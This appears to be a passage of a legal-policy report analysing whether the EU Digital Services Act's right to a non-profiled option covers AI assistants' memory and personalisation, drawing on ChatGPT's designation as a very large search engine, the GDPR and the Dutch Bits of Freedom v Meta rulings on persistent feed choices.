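| Accounts the user follows | Allowed in date order | Probably not allowed |
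| Items watched in this session | Not allowed as evidence of the user's interests | Not allowed |

On the wide reading of profiling, Meta's chronological feed of followed accounts would probably be unlawful as the only alternative to its profiled feed. An assistant with personalisation switched off would have to ignore saved notes and custom instructions. It might also be unable to use a model trained on the user's own chats, because the model relies on data the company collected from them. In that case, the company would have to retrain the model before it could offer an option without profiling.

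The definition is the better guide, because Article 38 refers to it expressly and the court refers to profiling again in its next paragraph. The court was answering Amazon's complaint that the rule harmed customers, and its answer did not depend on how much personal data the alternative may use. It also remarked that Amazon had not explained why marketplaces could not let customers search by criteria, which would make little sense if a shop could use nothing that a customer enters. Freshfields' interpretation, under which a system may use only the personal data that people entered themselves, falls between the two readings. Still, a user could cite the court's sentence against a platform that processes a lot of personal data and calls it something other than profiling.

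### The layers of an assistant

The Working Party wrote before today's assistants existed, and the EDPB's chapter on recommender systems does not cover them. This section therefore bases its answers about what counts as profiling in an assistant on the definition of profiling and on the comparison with feeds.

The simplest case is a user who asks for short answers. The assistant can follow "Answer briefly" in every chat without inferring anything about the user. If it shortens its answers because the user kept skipping the long ones, it has predicted a preference from behaviour. Learning a person's tastes from their choices between answers is an almost textbook example of profiling, because the system predicts what that person will prefer.

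The saved note "is vegetarian" could be a declaration, if the user said so, or an inference, if the assistant concluded it from ten requests for lentil recipes. The note reads the same in both cases, so a company that wanted to respect the distinction would have to record where each note came from.

It is harder to separate what the user said from what the assistant guesses when the assistant uses a note that the user is vegetarian. A recipe website can apply "vegetarian" as a filter. A language model processes the note together with everything else in the prompt, and might leave out meat, avoid a restaurant known for its steaks and answer as if the user worries about the climate. Leaving out meat follows from what the user said, but the worry about the climate is a guess about their opinions. Both can affect a single answer without leaving a separate record.

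A dispute about sensitive data shows why the missing record matters. DOT Europe argues that buying kosher food is not in itself an inferred religious belief. It says a company uses sensitive data for an advert only if it creates such an inference or attributes the trait to the user. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius take the broader view that a social network already uses sensitive data when it records someone's frequent visits to a page of kosher recipes, even if advertisers can target only people interested in "recipes". If regulators applied DOT Europe's test to assistants, much of their profiling could escape it, because a model can treat someone as Jewish without writing that down.

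Searching old chats mostly brings back the user's own words, so it is similar to using a saved fact. An assistant is profiling when it summarises chats about cheap lentils and sore joints by inferring that the user likes quiet weekends. Meta is also profiling when it infers interests from a person's Instagram activity and uses them in its assistant.

Reading the current conversation is more like answering a search. The user wrote the messages for the assistant to use, and without them it could not understand "make it cheaper". But it can also evaluate the user during the chat, for example by concluding from their mistakes that they are new to algebra. Read literally, the definition counts this as profiling, just as with the three cooking videos. However, a right to refuse it would make the assistant useless as a tutor, and the user can escape the judgement by opening a new chat, unless the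 assistant has saved it.

In pooled training, the developer finds patterns in many people's chats but does not apply them to a particular person, much like the business that wants an overview of its customers. Profiling can occur later, if the finished model receives a user's notes and guesses that user's tastes from patterns it learned from other people. Without notes, the model's answer is not based on a profile of the user, even if the user's own chats helped to train it.

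### The argument that people may refuse memory

The case for treating memory like a profiled feed can be set out in steps:

1. Memory is automated processing of personal data.
2. An assistant uses memory to work out what a particular user wants or needs.
3. Working this out means evaluating the user, so memory is profiling.
4. People may refuse profiling by a service that shapes what they see.
5. Users may therefore refuse memory.

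Memory clearly involves automated processing of personal data, and companies clearly offer it so that answers suit the user. The argument is weaker when it moves from suiting users to evaluating them, because an assistant can follow the instruction "always give me vegetarian recipes" without evaluating the user. The argument therefore shows that some memory is profiling, but not that all of it is.

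Current law also gives people no general right to refuse profiling. According to the Working Party, companies may profile people if they follow the data protection principles and have a lawful basis. Article 38 adds a right of refusal only for recommender systems on the largest services, and whether an assistant contains one is a separate question. But where a company relies on consent, as Google does for Gemini's Memory in the EU, users can withdraw it at any time without proving that anyone profiled them, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

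Someone who defends memory in assistants could accept all this and still reject the comparison with feeds. Instagram learns from people who are only watching videos, but someone who tells an assistant about a bad knee usually wants it to take the knee into account. A waiter who forgets a customer's allergy between courses is not respecting their privacy. This objection seems right for declared preferences, and a switch that erased "I'm allergic to nuts" could be dangerous.

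But the objection does not apply to much beyond declared preferences. A person who mentions their knee while planning a walk has not asked the assistant to bring it up in a job application six months later. Nor have they declared the conclusions the assistant drew for itself. Someone who wanted a fact used in March may also not want it used in June. The objection is a good reason to keep declared preferences available when profiling is off, but a poor reason to deny people the choice to switch it off.

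### A workable line and its doubtful cases

A usable rule for assistants would consider both where information came from and what the assistant does with it. An assistant could apply a fact or instruction that the user gave it to keep, for its evident purpose, without profiling. It would be profiling if the system drew its own conclusions about the user from their behaviour, from several remarks together or from another service, whether it stored them as a sentence, a summary or a list of numbers. The rule would not cover the current conversation unless the assistant kept its conclusions about the user afterwards. Nor would it cover training on users' pooled data, which would need a separate opt-out.

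This line gives users less than a full personalisation switch would. With profiling off, an assistant could still mention a knee problem that the user once asked it to remember. To let users stop that too, legislators would have to name memory in the rule, because "profiling" does not clearly cover it.

It is unclear whether remarks that the assistant saves without being asked count as profiling. The user declared the fact, but software decided that it was worth keeping. The cautious solution is to switch these notes off together with the inferences, since the user can always ask for a note again. Small inferences from a declared fact are also hard to classify. Most vegetarians would be glad if the assistant left steakhouses out of its restaurant suggestions, and few would call that a profile, but there is no obvious line between this inference and the guess about the climate.

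The rule on feeds fits information about other people worst. When Meta's Muse agent stores the diet of a user's friend, the friend has declared nothing to the agent. Any conclusions the agent draws about the friend could be profiling, because the GDPR's definition covers any natural person. But Article 38 gives the option of avoiding profiling to the people who use a service, not to the people they talk about.

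## Whether the rule already covers ChatGPT and other assistants

Article 38 lets users refuse profiling by an assistant only if the assistant belongs to a very large platform or search engine and uses the profile in a recommender system. ChatGPT has met the first condition since 31 August 2026. Whether it meets the second depends on what it is producing, which could be a choice of restaurants, a poem or a reminder.

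### The designation of 31 August 2026

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category that until then contained only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), compared with 364 million for Google Search and 119 million for Bing. The Commission published these numbers without endorsing how the companies counted users. ChatGPT's number covers only its search feature, and it is growing quickly. It rose from 120.4 million in the six months to September 2025, according to Lorente and Gardhouse's *Between search and platform* (2026), to 185.6 million in the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

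Article 3(j) of the DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites by entering a query on any subject, and that returns results "in any format". The European Commission reasoned in its press release that ChatGPT responds to prompts "including by searching the web" and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued for this classification in February, on the grounds that a chatbot's summary of relevant websites does much the same job as a list of links. OpenAI did not contest the classification, according to Olaizola Rosenblat's *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (2026).

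The case that the rule already covers ChatGPT is weakest on whether ChatGPT is an "intermediary" service. The DSA lists three kinds of intermediary service (transmission, caching and hosting) and does not assign search engines to any of them. Lorente and Gardhouse place ChatGPT under hosting because it stores users' prompts. Hacker and colleagues object that the model, not the user, produces the text. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that the prompt is hosted content, even if the answer may not be. This is convincing for people who reopen old chats, but less so for someone who types one question and would not care if OpenAI deleted it. The same doubt applies to Google Search, however, so it is unlikely to undo ChatGPT's designation by itself.

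News reports gave different dates for the start of the new duties. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (MLex, 2026) both gave the end of November, which would allow only three months. PPC Land gave the end of December. The Commission's page allows four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". Four months from 31 August is 31 December, which fits PPC Land's date. ChatGPT was therefore not yet required to offer a non-profiled option at the start of December 2026. A late-November copy of OpenAI's help page explains how to report illegal content but does not mention such an option.

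### What counts as a recommender system in ChatGPT

Article 3(s) defines a recommender system as a system "used by an online platform" to suggest or prioritise "specific information". The definition includes the results of a user's search and any other way of determining the "relative order or prominence" of what appears on the screen.

The definition's reference to online platforms cannot be meant literally, because a search engine could then never have a recommender system, and Article 38 would impose nothing on search engines despite naming them. The act as the Council of the European Union prepared it for adoption also requires providers of very large search engines to consider "the design of their recommender systems" when they assess risks. The drafters seem to have added search engines to the later articles and forgotten to adjust the definition.

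Suppose the vegetarian user in Ghent asks ChatGPT where to eat on Saturday. It searches the web, picks some of the pages it finds and cites them. This fits the definition easily, since ChatGPT is selecting information and giving some of it more prominence as the result of a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, also describe ChatGPT as selecting, ranking and citing sources. If a profile of the user influences which pages ChatGPT picks, Article 38 should entitle the user to a selection made without the profile.

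The written answer is harder to classify. Olaizola Rosenblat points out that ChatGPT produces a synthesised text, which makes it less obvious than a ranked list does what the system has prioritised. Still, if ChatGPT has read about eight restaurants and describes three, with a quiet café first, it has in effect ranked them. A company should not be able to escape the rule by turning a list into a paragraph. But a poem or a translation contains no separate items for the system to order, and calling it a recommendation would make the term too broad to be useful.

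A reasonable test is whether the answer selects among things that exist independently of it, such as businesses, products, articles or events. The restaurant answer would meet this test. An explanation of photosynthesis mostly would not, even if ChatGPT simplified it after inferring from old chats that the user knows little biology. Under this test, the rule would miss much of what memory does, because memory also affects how an assistant explains things, how long its answers are and how readily it agrees with the user.

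Follow-up prompts, the suggested next questions that an assistant may display under an answer, are closer to the wording of Article 3(s), because the system picks a specific piece of text and suggests it, as a search engine does with related searches. The system needs no profile to suggest "Which of these has a terrace?", because it can derive the question from the restaurants on the screen. "Which of these is cheapest?" might come from the same list, or from months of chats suggesting that the user is short of money, and only the company can easily tell which.

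An assistant's output most resembles a feed when it sends a message without any request. If ChatGPT greeted the user each morning with three news stories chosen on the basis of past chats, the selection would depend entirely on the profile, because the user would have typed nothing. Article 3(s) covers this, since it does not require a search. A reminder that the user asked for, such as one about Saturday's physiotherapy, is different because the assistant is only carrying out an instruction. However, the definition of a search engine depends on queries, so OpenAI could argue that an unrequested message is not part of the service that the Commission designated.

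OpenAI could also reply that it already offers what Article 38 requires. Olaizola Rosenblat thinks ChatGPT's memory across sessions should count as profiling, and that OpenAI could satisfy the rule by letting users turn memory off and open a temporary chat. But she adds that users may reveal their occupation, health and politics in a single session, and that ChatGPT uses these details later in that session. This matters less if using the current conversation does not count as profiling. A more practical obstacle is that temporary chats can draw on existing memories by default, so OpenAI would have to point to the "Unpersonalized" version.

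### Chat without a web search

ChatGPT automatically searches the web for some questions and not others, so one conversation can mix searched answers with answers that come only from the model's training. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT uses search for 46% of queries. If Article 38 covers only those queries, it would not apply to more than half of them overall.

The narrow reading has good support. A model that answers from its weights is not searching websites, and the designation is based on OpenAI's user figures, which cover only search. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging service, but they note that the ChatGPT decision does not appear to separate the product's functions. According to Recital 119 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, a chatbot can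 be a search engine "to the extent" that it searches websites, which suggests that its other functions do not count as one.

Lorente and Gardhouse defend a wider reading of Article 3(j). They argue that a trained model holds a compressed version of much of the internet, which works somewhat like a search index, and that people use both to find information. In their view, excluding answers that a model gives without searching the web would put form above substance. The comparison explains why a wrong answer can do the same damage whether or not the model searched. It is less persuasive as a reading of the article's text, because a model running on a laptop with no internet connection would then count as a search engine.

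Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest another route through Article 34, which requires very large services to assess risks from their "related systems". The chat function may be one. The Commission has said that the designation gives it power to investigate any related system. This could bring memory in ordinary chats into OpenAI's risk assessment, and Article 35 could then require design changes if the risks were serious. But Article 38 does not mention related systems, so this route would not by itself give users an option without profiling.

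The narrow reading seems more likely to prevail for Article 38, but it would be awkward to apply. The same notes about the user go into the prompt whether or not the model searches the web. If OpenAI removed them only for answers that use web search, ChatGPT might recommend a restaurant without using the user's tastes, then use them to suggest what to wear there. A single switch for the whole conversation would be easier to understand and probably easier to build, although the law may require less.

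### Whether the rules on access and manipulative design apply

The supporting rules leave a gap here, because Articles 25 and 27 address only online platforms.

| Provision | Addressed to | Position of ChatGPT as a search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Article 25 (manipulative design) | Online platforms | Not bound |
| Article 27 (explanation and control) | Online platforms | Not bound |
| Article 38 (non-profiled option) | Very large platforms and search engines | Bound from around the turn of the year |
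| Recital 94 (direct access to the choice) | Very large platforms and search engines | Helps to interpret Article 38 |
| Articles 34 and 35 (assessing and reducing systemic risks, including through interface design) | Very large platforms and search engines | Bound from around the turn of the year |

Article 38 begins with the words "In addition to the requirements set out in Article 27". This phrase most naturally means that very large platforms, which Article 27 already binds, must comply with both articles. A user could argue instead that it extends Article 27 to every service that Article 38 names. PPC Land counts ranking transparency among the duties that come with ChatGPT's new status, but Article 27 is a doubtful basis for that duty.

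The gap weakens the rules on access but does not remove them. OpenAI must still "provide" an option, which arguably means one that users can find, and Recital 94 supports this reading. But a TikTok user can cite an article that specifies where the control must be and allows them to change their choice at any time, while a ChatGPT user would have to infer both from the word "provide" and a recital.

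Article 25 would not apply if ChatGPT, classed as a search engine, asked a user every morning to turn memory back on. Users may lose less protection than this suggests, because Article 25 excludes practices covered by the GDPR or the directive on unfair commercial practices. Those laws bind OpenAI anyway, and pestering people into sharing more personal data is mainly a problem under the GDPR. Users lose most when a manipulative design falls outside both laws.

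Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT is also an online platform, which would close the gap. Paying ChatGPT users can create custom GPTs, versions of the assistant with their own instructions and files, and publish them for other users to find. OpenAI stores this material for its users and makes it available to the public. If this makes ChatGPT an online platform, Articles 25 and 27 would apply even if it had fewer than 45 million users. However, they might apply only to the pages where people browse custom GPTs, and the DSA excludes public sharing that is a "minor and purely ancillary feature" of another service. The Commission has so far described ChatGPT only as a search engine.

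### Personalised advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT across 31 markets a week before the designation. Olaizola Rosenblat describes them as "sponsored" cards beneath the answers that only users of the free version and the cheap Go subscription see. According to PPC Land, OpenAI at first selected the adverts in Europe by conversation topic, the user's general location and device type, without personalisation.

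Article 38 probably does not cover adverts. The DSA defines advertising separately and regulates it in separate articles, and Article 34 lists recommender systems and "systems for selecting and presenting advertisements" as separate sources of risk. A user could still argue that a system that picks one advert from thousands is suggesting specific information, and so meets the definition of a recommender system. If Article 38 does not cover adverts and OpenAI later uses memory to choose them, it could show profiled adverts under unprofiled answers, even though a user might expect the non-profiled option to stop both.

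The DSA's direct limits on such adverts have the same gap as Articles 25 and 27. Article 26 bans adverts based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health or religion, and Article 28 bans showing profiled adverts to users the provider knows are minors. Both apply only to online platforms. PPC Land presents these two articles as applying once a service is designated, which is right for Reddit and Roblox but uncertain for ChatGPT. The duty to publish a repository of adverts also covers very large search engines.

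An advert chosen by topic can also be quite personal. An advert for knee braces under a chat about knee pain is probably contextual and not profiled, like an advert for rackets on a tennis website, but it is more personal because the chat's only reader also wrote part of it. Advertisers give OpenAI "context hints" that describe the conversations in which they want to appear. Olaizola Rosenblat wants OpenAI to publish these hints so that outsiders can see whether a company asked to appear in chats where people describe their symptoms.

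Memory could affect even a contextual advert. Suppose a user asks only for a weekend plan, and ChatGPT uses a saved memory of their bad knee to suggest a swim "to spare your joints". If the advertising system treats that answer as part of the topic, the user sees adverts for knee braces because of something they said months ago, even though the system had no direct access to the saved memory. A rule that treated answers and adverts as completely separate would miss this.

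### The assistants outside Article 38

Claude falls outside the rule because, by Anthropic's calculation, its average monthly users in the EU were "well below" the threshold of 45 million in the six months to October 2025. A Claude user with a year of saved memories therefore has no right under Article 38, even though someone who asks ChatGPT to recommend a restaurant once a month will have one.

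An assistant can also come under the DSA through the service that contains it. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports that the Commission said in October 2025 that large AI models could fall under the act if a company integrated them into a designated service. The AI answers in Google Search would qualify, but Google's separate Gemini app was not among the three designated search engines on 31 August 2026. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X that covered its recommender systems and its built-in assistant, Grok. WhatsApp is a less clear case because the Commission designated it for Channels, its public broadcast feature. A private chat there with Meta's assistant therefore raises the same question as messaging on Snapchat.

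Coverage also depends on the user's country. PPC Land noted in August 2026 that Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway had not yet adopted the DSA through their agreement with the EU, although the GDPR applies there. Article 38 therefore did not cover ChatGPT users in Norway, however many people in the EU used the service.

### Rights that do not depend on size

The GDPR applies to Claude as much as to ChatGPT, and the DSA leaves it in force. When a user withdraws consent under Article 7(3), the company must stop the processing that depended on that consent, but processing done before the withdrawal remains lawful. If an assistant's memory relies on consent, withdrawing it works almost like switching off personalisation.

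Article 21 gives people a right to object to the use of their data, mainly where a company relies on its "legitimate interests". This legal basis lets a company use data without consent if the person's interests do not outweigh its own. The user must give grounds specific to their situation. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons that override the user's interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. The right to object to direct marketing, and to any profiling connected with it, is absolute, and the user need not give a reason. If personalised adverts in a chat count as direct marketing, as they plausibly do, this right is more useful against them than anything in Article 38.

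The AI Act adds little. It requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. It also bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Neither rule gives people a way to turn off memory.

One could argue that the GDPR rights make a version of Article 38 for assistants unnecessary. Those rights apply to every company, however many users it has. They cover personal data in general, so nobody has to decide whether a paragraph is a recommendation or whether the model searched the web before writing it. A second rule about an assistant's memory would also mean a second regulator and, quite possibly, conflicting instructions.

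That argument is strong where memory rests on consent, as with Gemini in the EU. It is weaker elsewhere, because the company initially chooses the legal basis, and the user's rights depend on that choice. If the company claims that memory is necessary to perform its contract with the user, neither right applies, although a regulator could reject the claim. If it relies on legitimate interests, users need grounds to object that relate to their particular situation, which Article 38 would not require, and simply disliking being remembered may not be enough.

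The GDPR also leaves open what the user gets after a successful objection. Article 21 can stop the processing, but it does not oblige a company to build a version of the service that works without it, which is the one thing Article 38 clearly does. An objection is also a request, and the company normally has a month to respond, with two more months allowed in complicated cases. That may be too late for someone who wants a restaurant recommendation for Saturday.

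## Finding the setting and having the choice last

A right to refuse profiling does little for someone who cannot find the control, or who has to use it again every time they open the app. Article 27(3) of the DSA requires the control to be "directly and easily accessible" where the platform orders information. Neither Article 27 nor Article 38 explicitly requires a choice to stay in force until the user changes it. A Dutch judge derived that requirement from users' right to select and modify their "preferred option" when the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta.

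### The design that Bits of Freedom challenged

Meta had offered chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram since March 2022, but both apps opened on the profiled feed. Bits of Freedom's *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), an extract of the summons, describes how switching worked. Instagram's Android app showed only the Instagram logo, with no sign that other feeds existed. On Facebook, users had to go to a separate menu. Those who found the chronological feed lost it when they closed the app, and they had to return to the profiled feed to read their direct messages. Users could also sort the comments under one post by date, but the comments under the next post opened in the profiled order again.

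Bits of Freedom wrote to Meta on 1 August 2025, and the two sides' lawyers met on 20 August without reaching agreement. The group sued on 8 September on behalf of all Dutch users, whom it estimated at about 9.9 million on Facebook and 8.2 million on Instagram. It chose summary proceedings, a fast procedure for provisional orders, because the Netherlands was to elect a new parliament on 29 October.

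It asked for a lasting choice that was easy to find. It also asked Meta to put the word "Profiled" above every profiled feed, show a pop-up about the alternatives whenever the app started, and explain how much weight each of its ranking criteria carried.

### The ruling of 2 October 2025

The Amsterdam District Court examined Meta's apps screen by screen. The findings below are as reported in CADE Project's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*.

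| Screen | How users could leave the profiled version | Directly and easily accessible? |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram home, iPhone app and website | Through "For You" at the top of the screen | Yes |
| Instagram home, Android app | Through a menu hidden behind the logo | No |
| Instagram comments | Through "For You" on the same screen | Yes |
| Instagram Reels, apps and website | Through a hidden control, or one that appeared only after a swipe | No |
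| Facebook home | Through "Menu" and then "Overviews" | No |
| Facebook comments | By changing "Most relevant" to "Latest" | Yes |
| Facebook Reels | Not at all | No |

Facebook Reels failed for a more basic reason than the others, because it had no option without profiling. The judge did not accept a search page as a substitute.

The standard for access is fairly modest. Instagram's iPhone app met it with a small downward arrow beside "For You". Bits of Freedom argued on appeal that users would not understand the arrow, but the judges replied that it is a common symbol for a menu. A control apparently does not have to be labelled as turning profiling off, as long as users can see from the screen that there is another option.

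Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* quotes the central passages of the judge's reasoning on persistence. The judge reasoned that choosing a non-profiled feed takes a deliberate act. Someone who then moves from the home screen to Reels, or closes the app, has not decided to go back to the profiled feed, so Meta has undone the choice. He held that making people choose "again and again" was incompatible with the text of Article 27(3). He also found that it led to choice fatigue, in which people who face the same decision too often stop making it with care or give up. For that reason, he held that the reset was also a dark pattern under Article 25.

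The argument from the text is the stronger of the two. The article lets users modify their preferred option, which makes sense only if the option stays in place until they do. It would therefore not be enough for Meta to say that users were free to switch "at any time", as the article also requires, because they could always switch again. The finding on fatigue has weaker support. According to DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025), the judge considered it plausible that repeated choices would tire users. That may be enough for a provisional order, but it does not show how many people gave up.

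The judge gave Meta two weeks to make the choice persistent and to fix the screens that had failed. Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. The group had asked for €250,000 a day and a cap of €100 million. The judge also refused to require the "Profiled" labels, the pop-up and the extra information about ranking criteria, and dismissed the claims against Meta's American parent company and its Dutch sales company. He did not rule on the functions users lost when they switched, because Bits of Freedom had not attached a demand to that complaint.

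### From the order to the appeal

Meta had argued that any orders should end with the election and that the changes would take six to twelve months. Fabbri takes the two arguments together as a sign that the company did not intend to comply at all. This does not prove intent, because lawyers often make alternative arguments, but if the judge had accepted both, the orders would have expired before Meta had to change anything.

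Meta appealed and asked for a suspension until 31 January 2026. It said the changes affected the core of its systems and needed privacy checks, testing and approval from Apple and Google. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the request on 28 October, the day before the election (*ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2025:2886*, 2025). The judges thought a quick temporary fix would save little time and carry much greater risks, and suspended the orders until 31 December. The election was the reason for the urgency, but Dutch voters still had the old design when they went to the polls.

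Meta told the court that it made the changes on 6 January 2026, but Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders* gives 1 January. About 4% of users had to wait until mid-March because Meta was still fixing faults that the changes had caused. If the 4% applied equally to both apps, that was roughly 400,000 people on Facebook and 330,000 on Instagram. For most users, the work took about three months. Bits of Freedom had said that two weeks would be enough, since X, LinkedIn and Bluesky already remembered such choices, while Meta had said it would take at least six months.

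The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) ruled on 10 March. By then Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it had breached the DSA, though it said it still disagreed and would contest the finding in full proceedings. The appeal was therefore mainly about urgency and money. Meta argued that the matter was no longer urgent after the election. The judges held that a claim to stop a continuing breach and protect people's freedom to gather information is urgent by nature.

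The judges also raised the cap on the penalty from €5 million to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the old cap after 50 days, and further delay would then have cost it nothing under the order. It would reach the new cap after 100 days. The judges refused the €100 million that Bits of Freedom again requested, and they did not decide whether Meta owed anything for the first days of January or for the users who were still waiting. The group had also asked for its full legal costs and received €4,697.

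### How much the case settles

DLA Piper advised all online platforms in October 2025 that persistence was now "the default expectation". This is sensible advice for designers, but it goes further than the case does. The orders are provisional, and a court that hears the full dispute could decide differently. They also protect only users in the Netherlands. And because Meta withdrew its main objections, the appeal judges upheld the order on persistence without examining the reasoning behind it, so that reasoning has only the authority of a court of first instance.

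Meta has since appealed in cassation to the Dutch Supreme Court, which checks whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but does not reassess the facts. Bits of Freedom reported the appeal on 21 May 2026, and no decision had been reported by early December. Fabbri thinks a victory for Bits of Freedom could set a precedent across the EU. This may be optimistic, since Meta gave up the objections that would have required the court of appeal to interpret Articles 25, 27 and 38. A victory for Meta could allow it to give Dutch users the old design again.

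In answers to parliament published in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the state's official record, Dutch ministers wrote that the judge's ruling on persistence interpreted existing EU rules and did not set a stricter Dutch standard. If that is right, Meta already has the same duty in Belgium, even though no Belgian court has ordered it to comply. But a government note in the same record adds that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on how to interpret the DSA, and the court has not yet ruled on the point.

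An Irish decision could have a wider effect, because Meta provides both apps in the EU through its Irish subsidiary. Bits of Freedom, EDRi and two other organisations complained to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, in April 2025 (EDRi, *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA*, 2026). The regulator opened two investigations on 5 May 2026 (Coimisiún na Meán, *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, 2026). They concern the same articles on access and manipulative design and could end in a fine.

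Meta asked the Irish High Court to halt both investigations, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook parent Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations* (2026). In November the same court rejected Elon Musk's challenge to another of the regulator's investigations. The Irish Times' *High Court rejects Elon Musk’s ‘lead’ challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigation* (2026) reports that the judge meant it as a lead judgment that would let him decide other cases more briefly. It is unclear whether Meta's case is one of them.

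### Temporary chats and the reset

Even if Articles 25 and 27 do not bind ChatGPT as a search engine, the Dutch reasoning is useful for judging an assistant's controls. A temporary chat, with the right option selected, gives answers without memory, but the next ordinary chat uses memory again. Someone who never wants personalised answers and opens ten chats a day would have to make the same choice about 3,650 times a year. Opening a new chat to ask about something else is not a decision to bring back the profile, just as moving from Instagram's home screen to Reels was not.

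Instagram undid its users' choice of feed, whereas a temporary chat ends when its name suggests it will, so offering one is not manipulative in itself. The comparison with Meta's reset becomes fair if a temporary chat is the only way to avoid profiling, or if a company presents it as its non-profiled option.

Assistants often have a lasting memory setting as well, but it tends to be in a settings menu, much as Facebook's chronological feed was behind "Menu" and "Overviews". A company can therefore have one control that is easy to find and another that lasts, but none that is both. A small button beside the message box could open the lasting setting. The Dutch judge accepted Instagram's arrow because most people know that it opens a menu, but there is no equally familiar symbol for memory. A plain word such as "Personalised" would be safer, even though the judge declined to impose a similar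 label on Meta.

A lasting setting also matters more for an assistant than for a feed, because forgetting to switch off personalisation has longer consequences. Someone who forgets on Instagram sees some profiled posts and can switch a minute later, but someone who forgets before asking an assistant about a diagnosis may create a saved memory that affects its answers for months.

### Devices, linked products and new versions

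The Dutch order requires Meta to keep a choice when the user moves between sections of a platform or reopens the app or website. It does not state whether a choice made on a phone must also apply on a laptop. For assistants it usually should, because memory is tied to the account and the company can store the user's refusal there too. The refusal is a small piece of personal data, but the company does not evaluate someone by recording that they said no to profiling. Keeping the choice is harder for people who use an assistant without an account, since the company may be able to store it only in the browser.

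Linked products are different, because people may want different things from them. Someone might enjoy a profiled Instagram feed but not want Meta's assistant to know what they watch there, or the reverse. The Dutch order does not require a choice on Instagram to apply on Facebook, although Bits of Freedom alleged that Meta could use signals from one to train the other's recommender system. A single refusal for everything a company owns would be simple, but it would switch off things the user never meant to refuse. A better rule would apply the choice to the whole assistant, including any information it takes from other products, and leave those products' own feeds unchanged. The assistant could offer to extend the choice to those feeds when the user makes it.

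Assistants also change faster than feeds. Suppose a user turns memory off in January, and in June the company adds a feature that summarises old chats and has its own setting. If that setting is on by default, the user is profiled again without having done anything, even though the company never reset the old choice. The user's refusal should cover any feature that does what they refused, not just the setting they changed. It should also still apply when the company replaces the underlying model or moves its settings to another menu.

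### Assistants without a screen

The DSA's definition of an online interface covers any software, so being spoken does not by itself exempt a voice assistant from the rule. But a spoken service has nowhere to display a control, so "directly accessible" needs another meaning. The nearest equivalent is a spoken command that works at any point in the conversation. A setting available only in a companion app would send the user elsewhere, as Facebook's menu did, and would be especially awkward for people who use voice because they cannot easily use a screen.

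A spoken command is easy to use but hard to discover, because people have to be told it exists, whereas they can see an arrow on the screen. The assistant could mention the command during setup and again the first time it uses a memory, for example by adding "I remembered your knee; you can tell me not to do that". Repeating this in every conversation would soon become tiresome. On a shared speaker, one person's refusal should not erase another's preferences, but the device may not recognise who is talking.

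An agent that works while its user is asleep is a harder case. If it compares forty hotels and books one, the user never sees the ranking. The control could go where the user assigns the task and where the agent reports back or asks for approval. When asking for approval, the agent might state that it used the user's past spending to choose the hotel, and offer to search again without it. This would work less well for small tasks that the agent completes without asking.

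Switching personalisation off should also affect standing tasks. Someone might tell an agent in spring to order groceries every Friday, then switch personalisation off in autumn. The agent should keep ordering vegetarian food if the user asked for it, but stop using what it inferred about their budget to choose the cheapest brands. If the setting applied only to new tasks, the old profile could keep shaping purchases for years.

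### Asking the assistant to stop

The most direct way for users to control personalisation in a conversation is to tell the assistant what they want. A user who can save a fact by typing "remember that I'm vegan" may reasonably expect to turn personalisation off by typing "stop using what you know about me". Where memory rests on consent, the GDPR supports that expectation, because it requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it.

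The model that receives the request may not control the software that adds memories to its prompt. It could reply that it will stop using them, and avoid mentioning the user's knee, while the note about the knee stayed in the prompt and continued to influence the plan. Any change might also last only until the end of the chat. The user would then be worse off than with no control at all, because they would believe they had switched personalisation off.

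A request in words should therefore count only if it changes the actual setting. The assistant could change the setting and confirm the change, or show the user a button for doing so. Confirmation would also help with ambiguous requests. "Stop bringing up my knee" is about one subject, and "forget it" usually just means "never mind". Switching personalisation back on should require an act that only the user can perform, because the assistant also reads emails and web pages written by other people, which could contain instructions to switch it on.

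### The case for choosing chat by chat

One could object that a setting that persists is the wrong goal for an assistant. People open a feed for much the same reason each time, but they may ask an assistant about dinner, a tax form and a friend's illness on the same afternoon. They may want it to use what it remembers about them for dinner but not for the friend's illness. A lasting switch makes them choose one setting for everything, and many would leave memory on because they sometimes need it. Those who turned it off might forget they had, and later wonder why the assistant kept asking the same questions. On this view, a choice at the start of each chat is more precise, and that outweighs the fatigue that worried the Dutch judge.

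The point about variety is right, and it explains why temporary chats are useful. It supports offering a control in each chat, but it does not justify withholding a lasting one. People who never want personalisation gain nothing from being asked again in every chat. A choice at the start of a chat also does not help with an agent that runs in the background, because there may be no new chat in which to make it.

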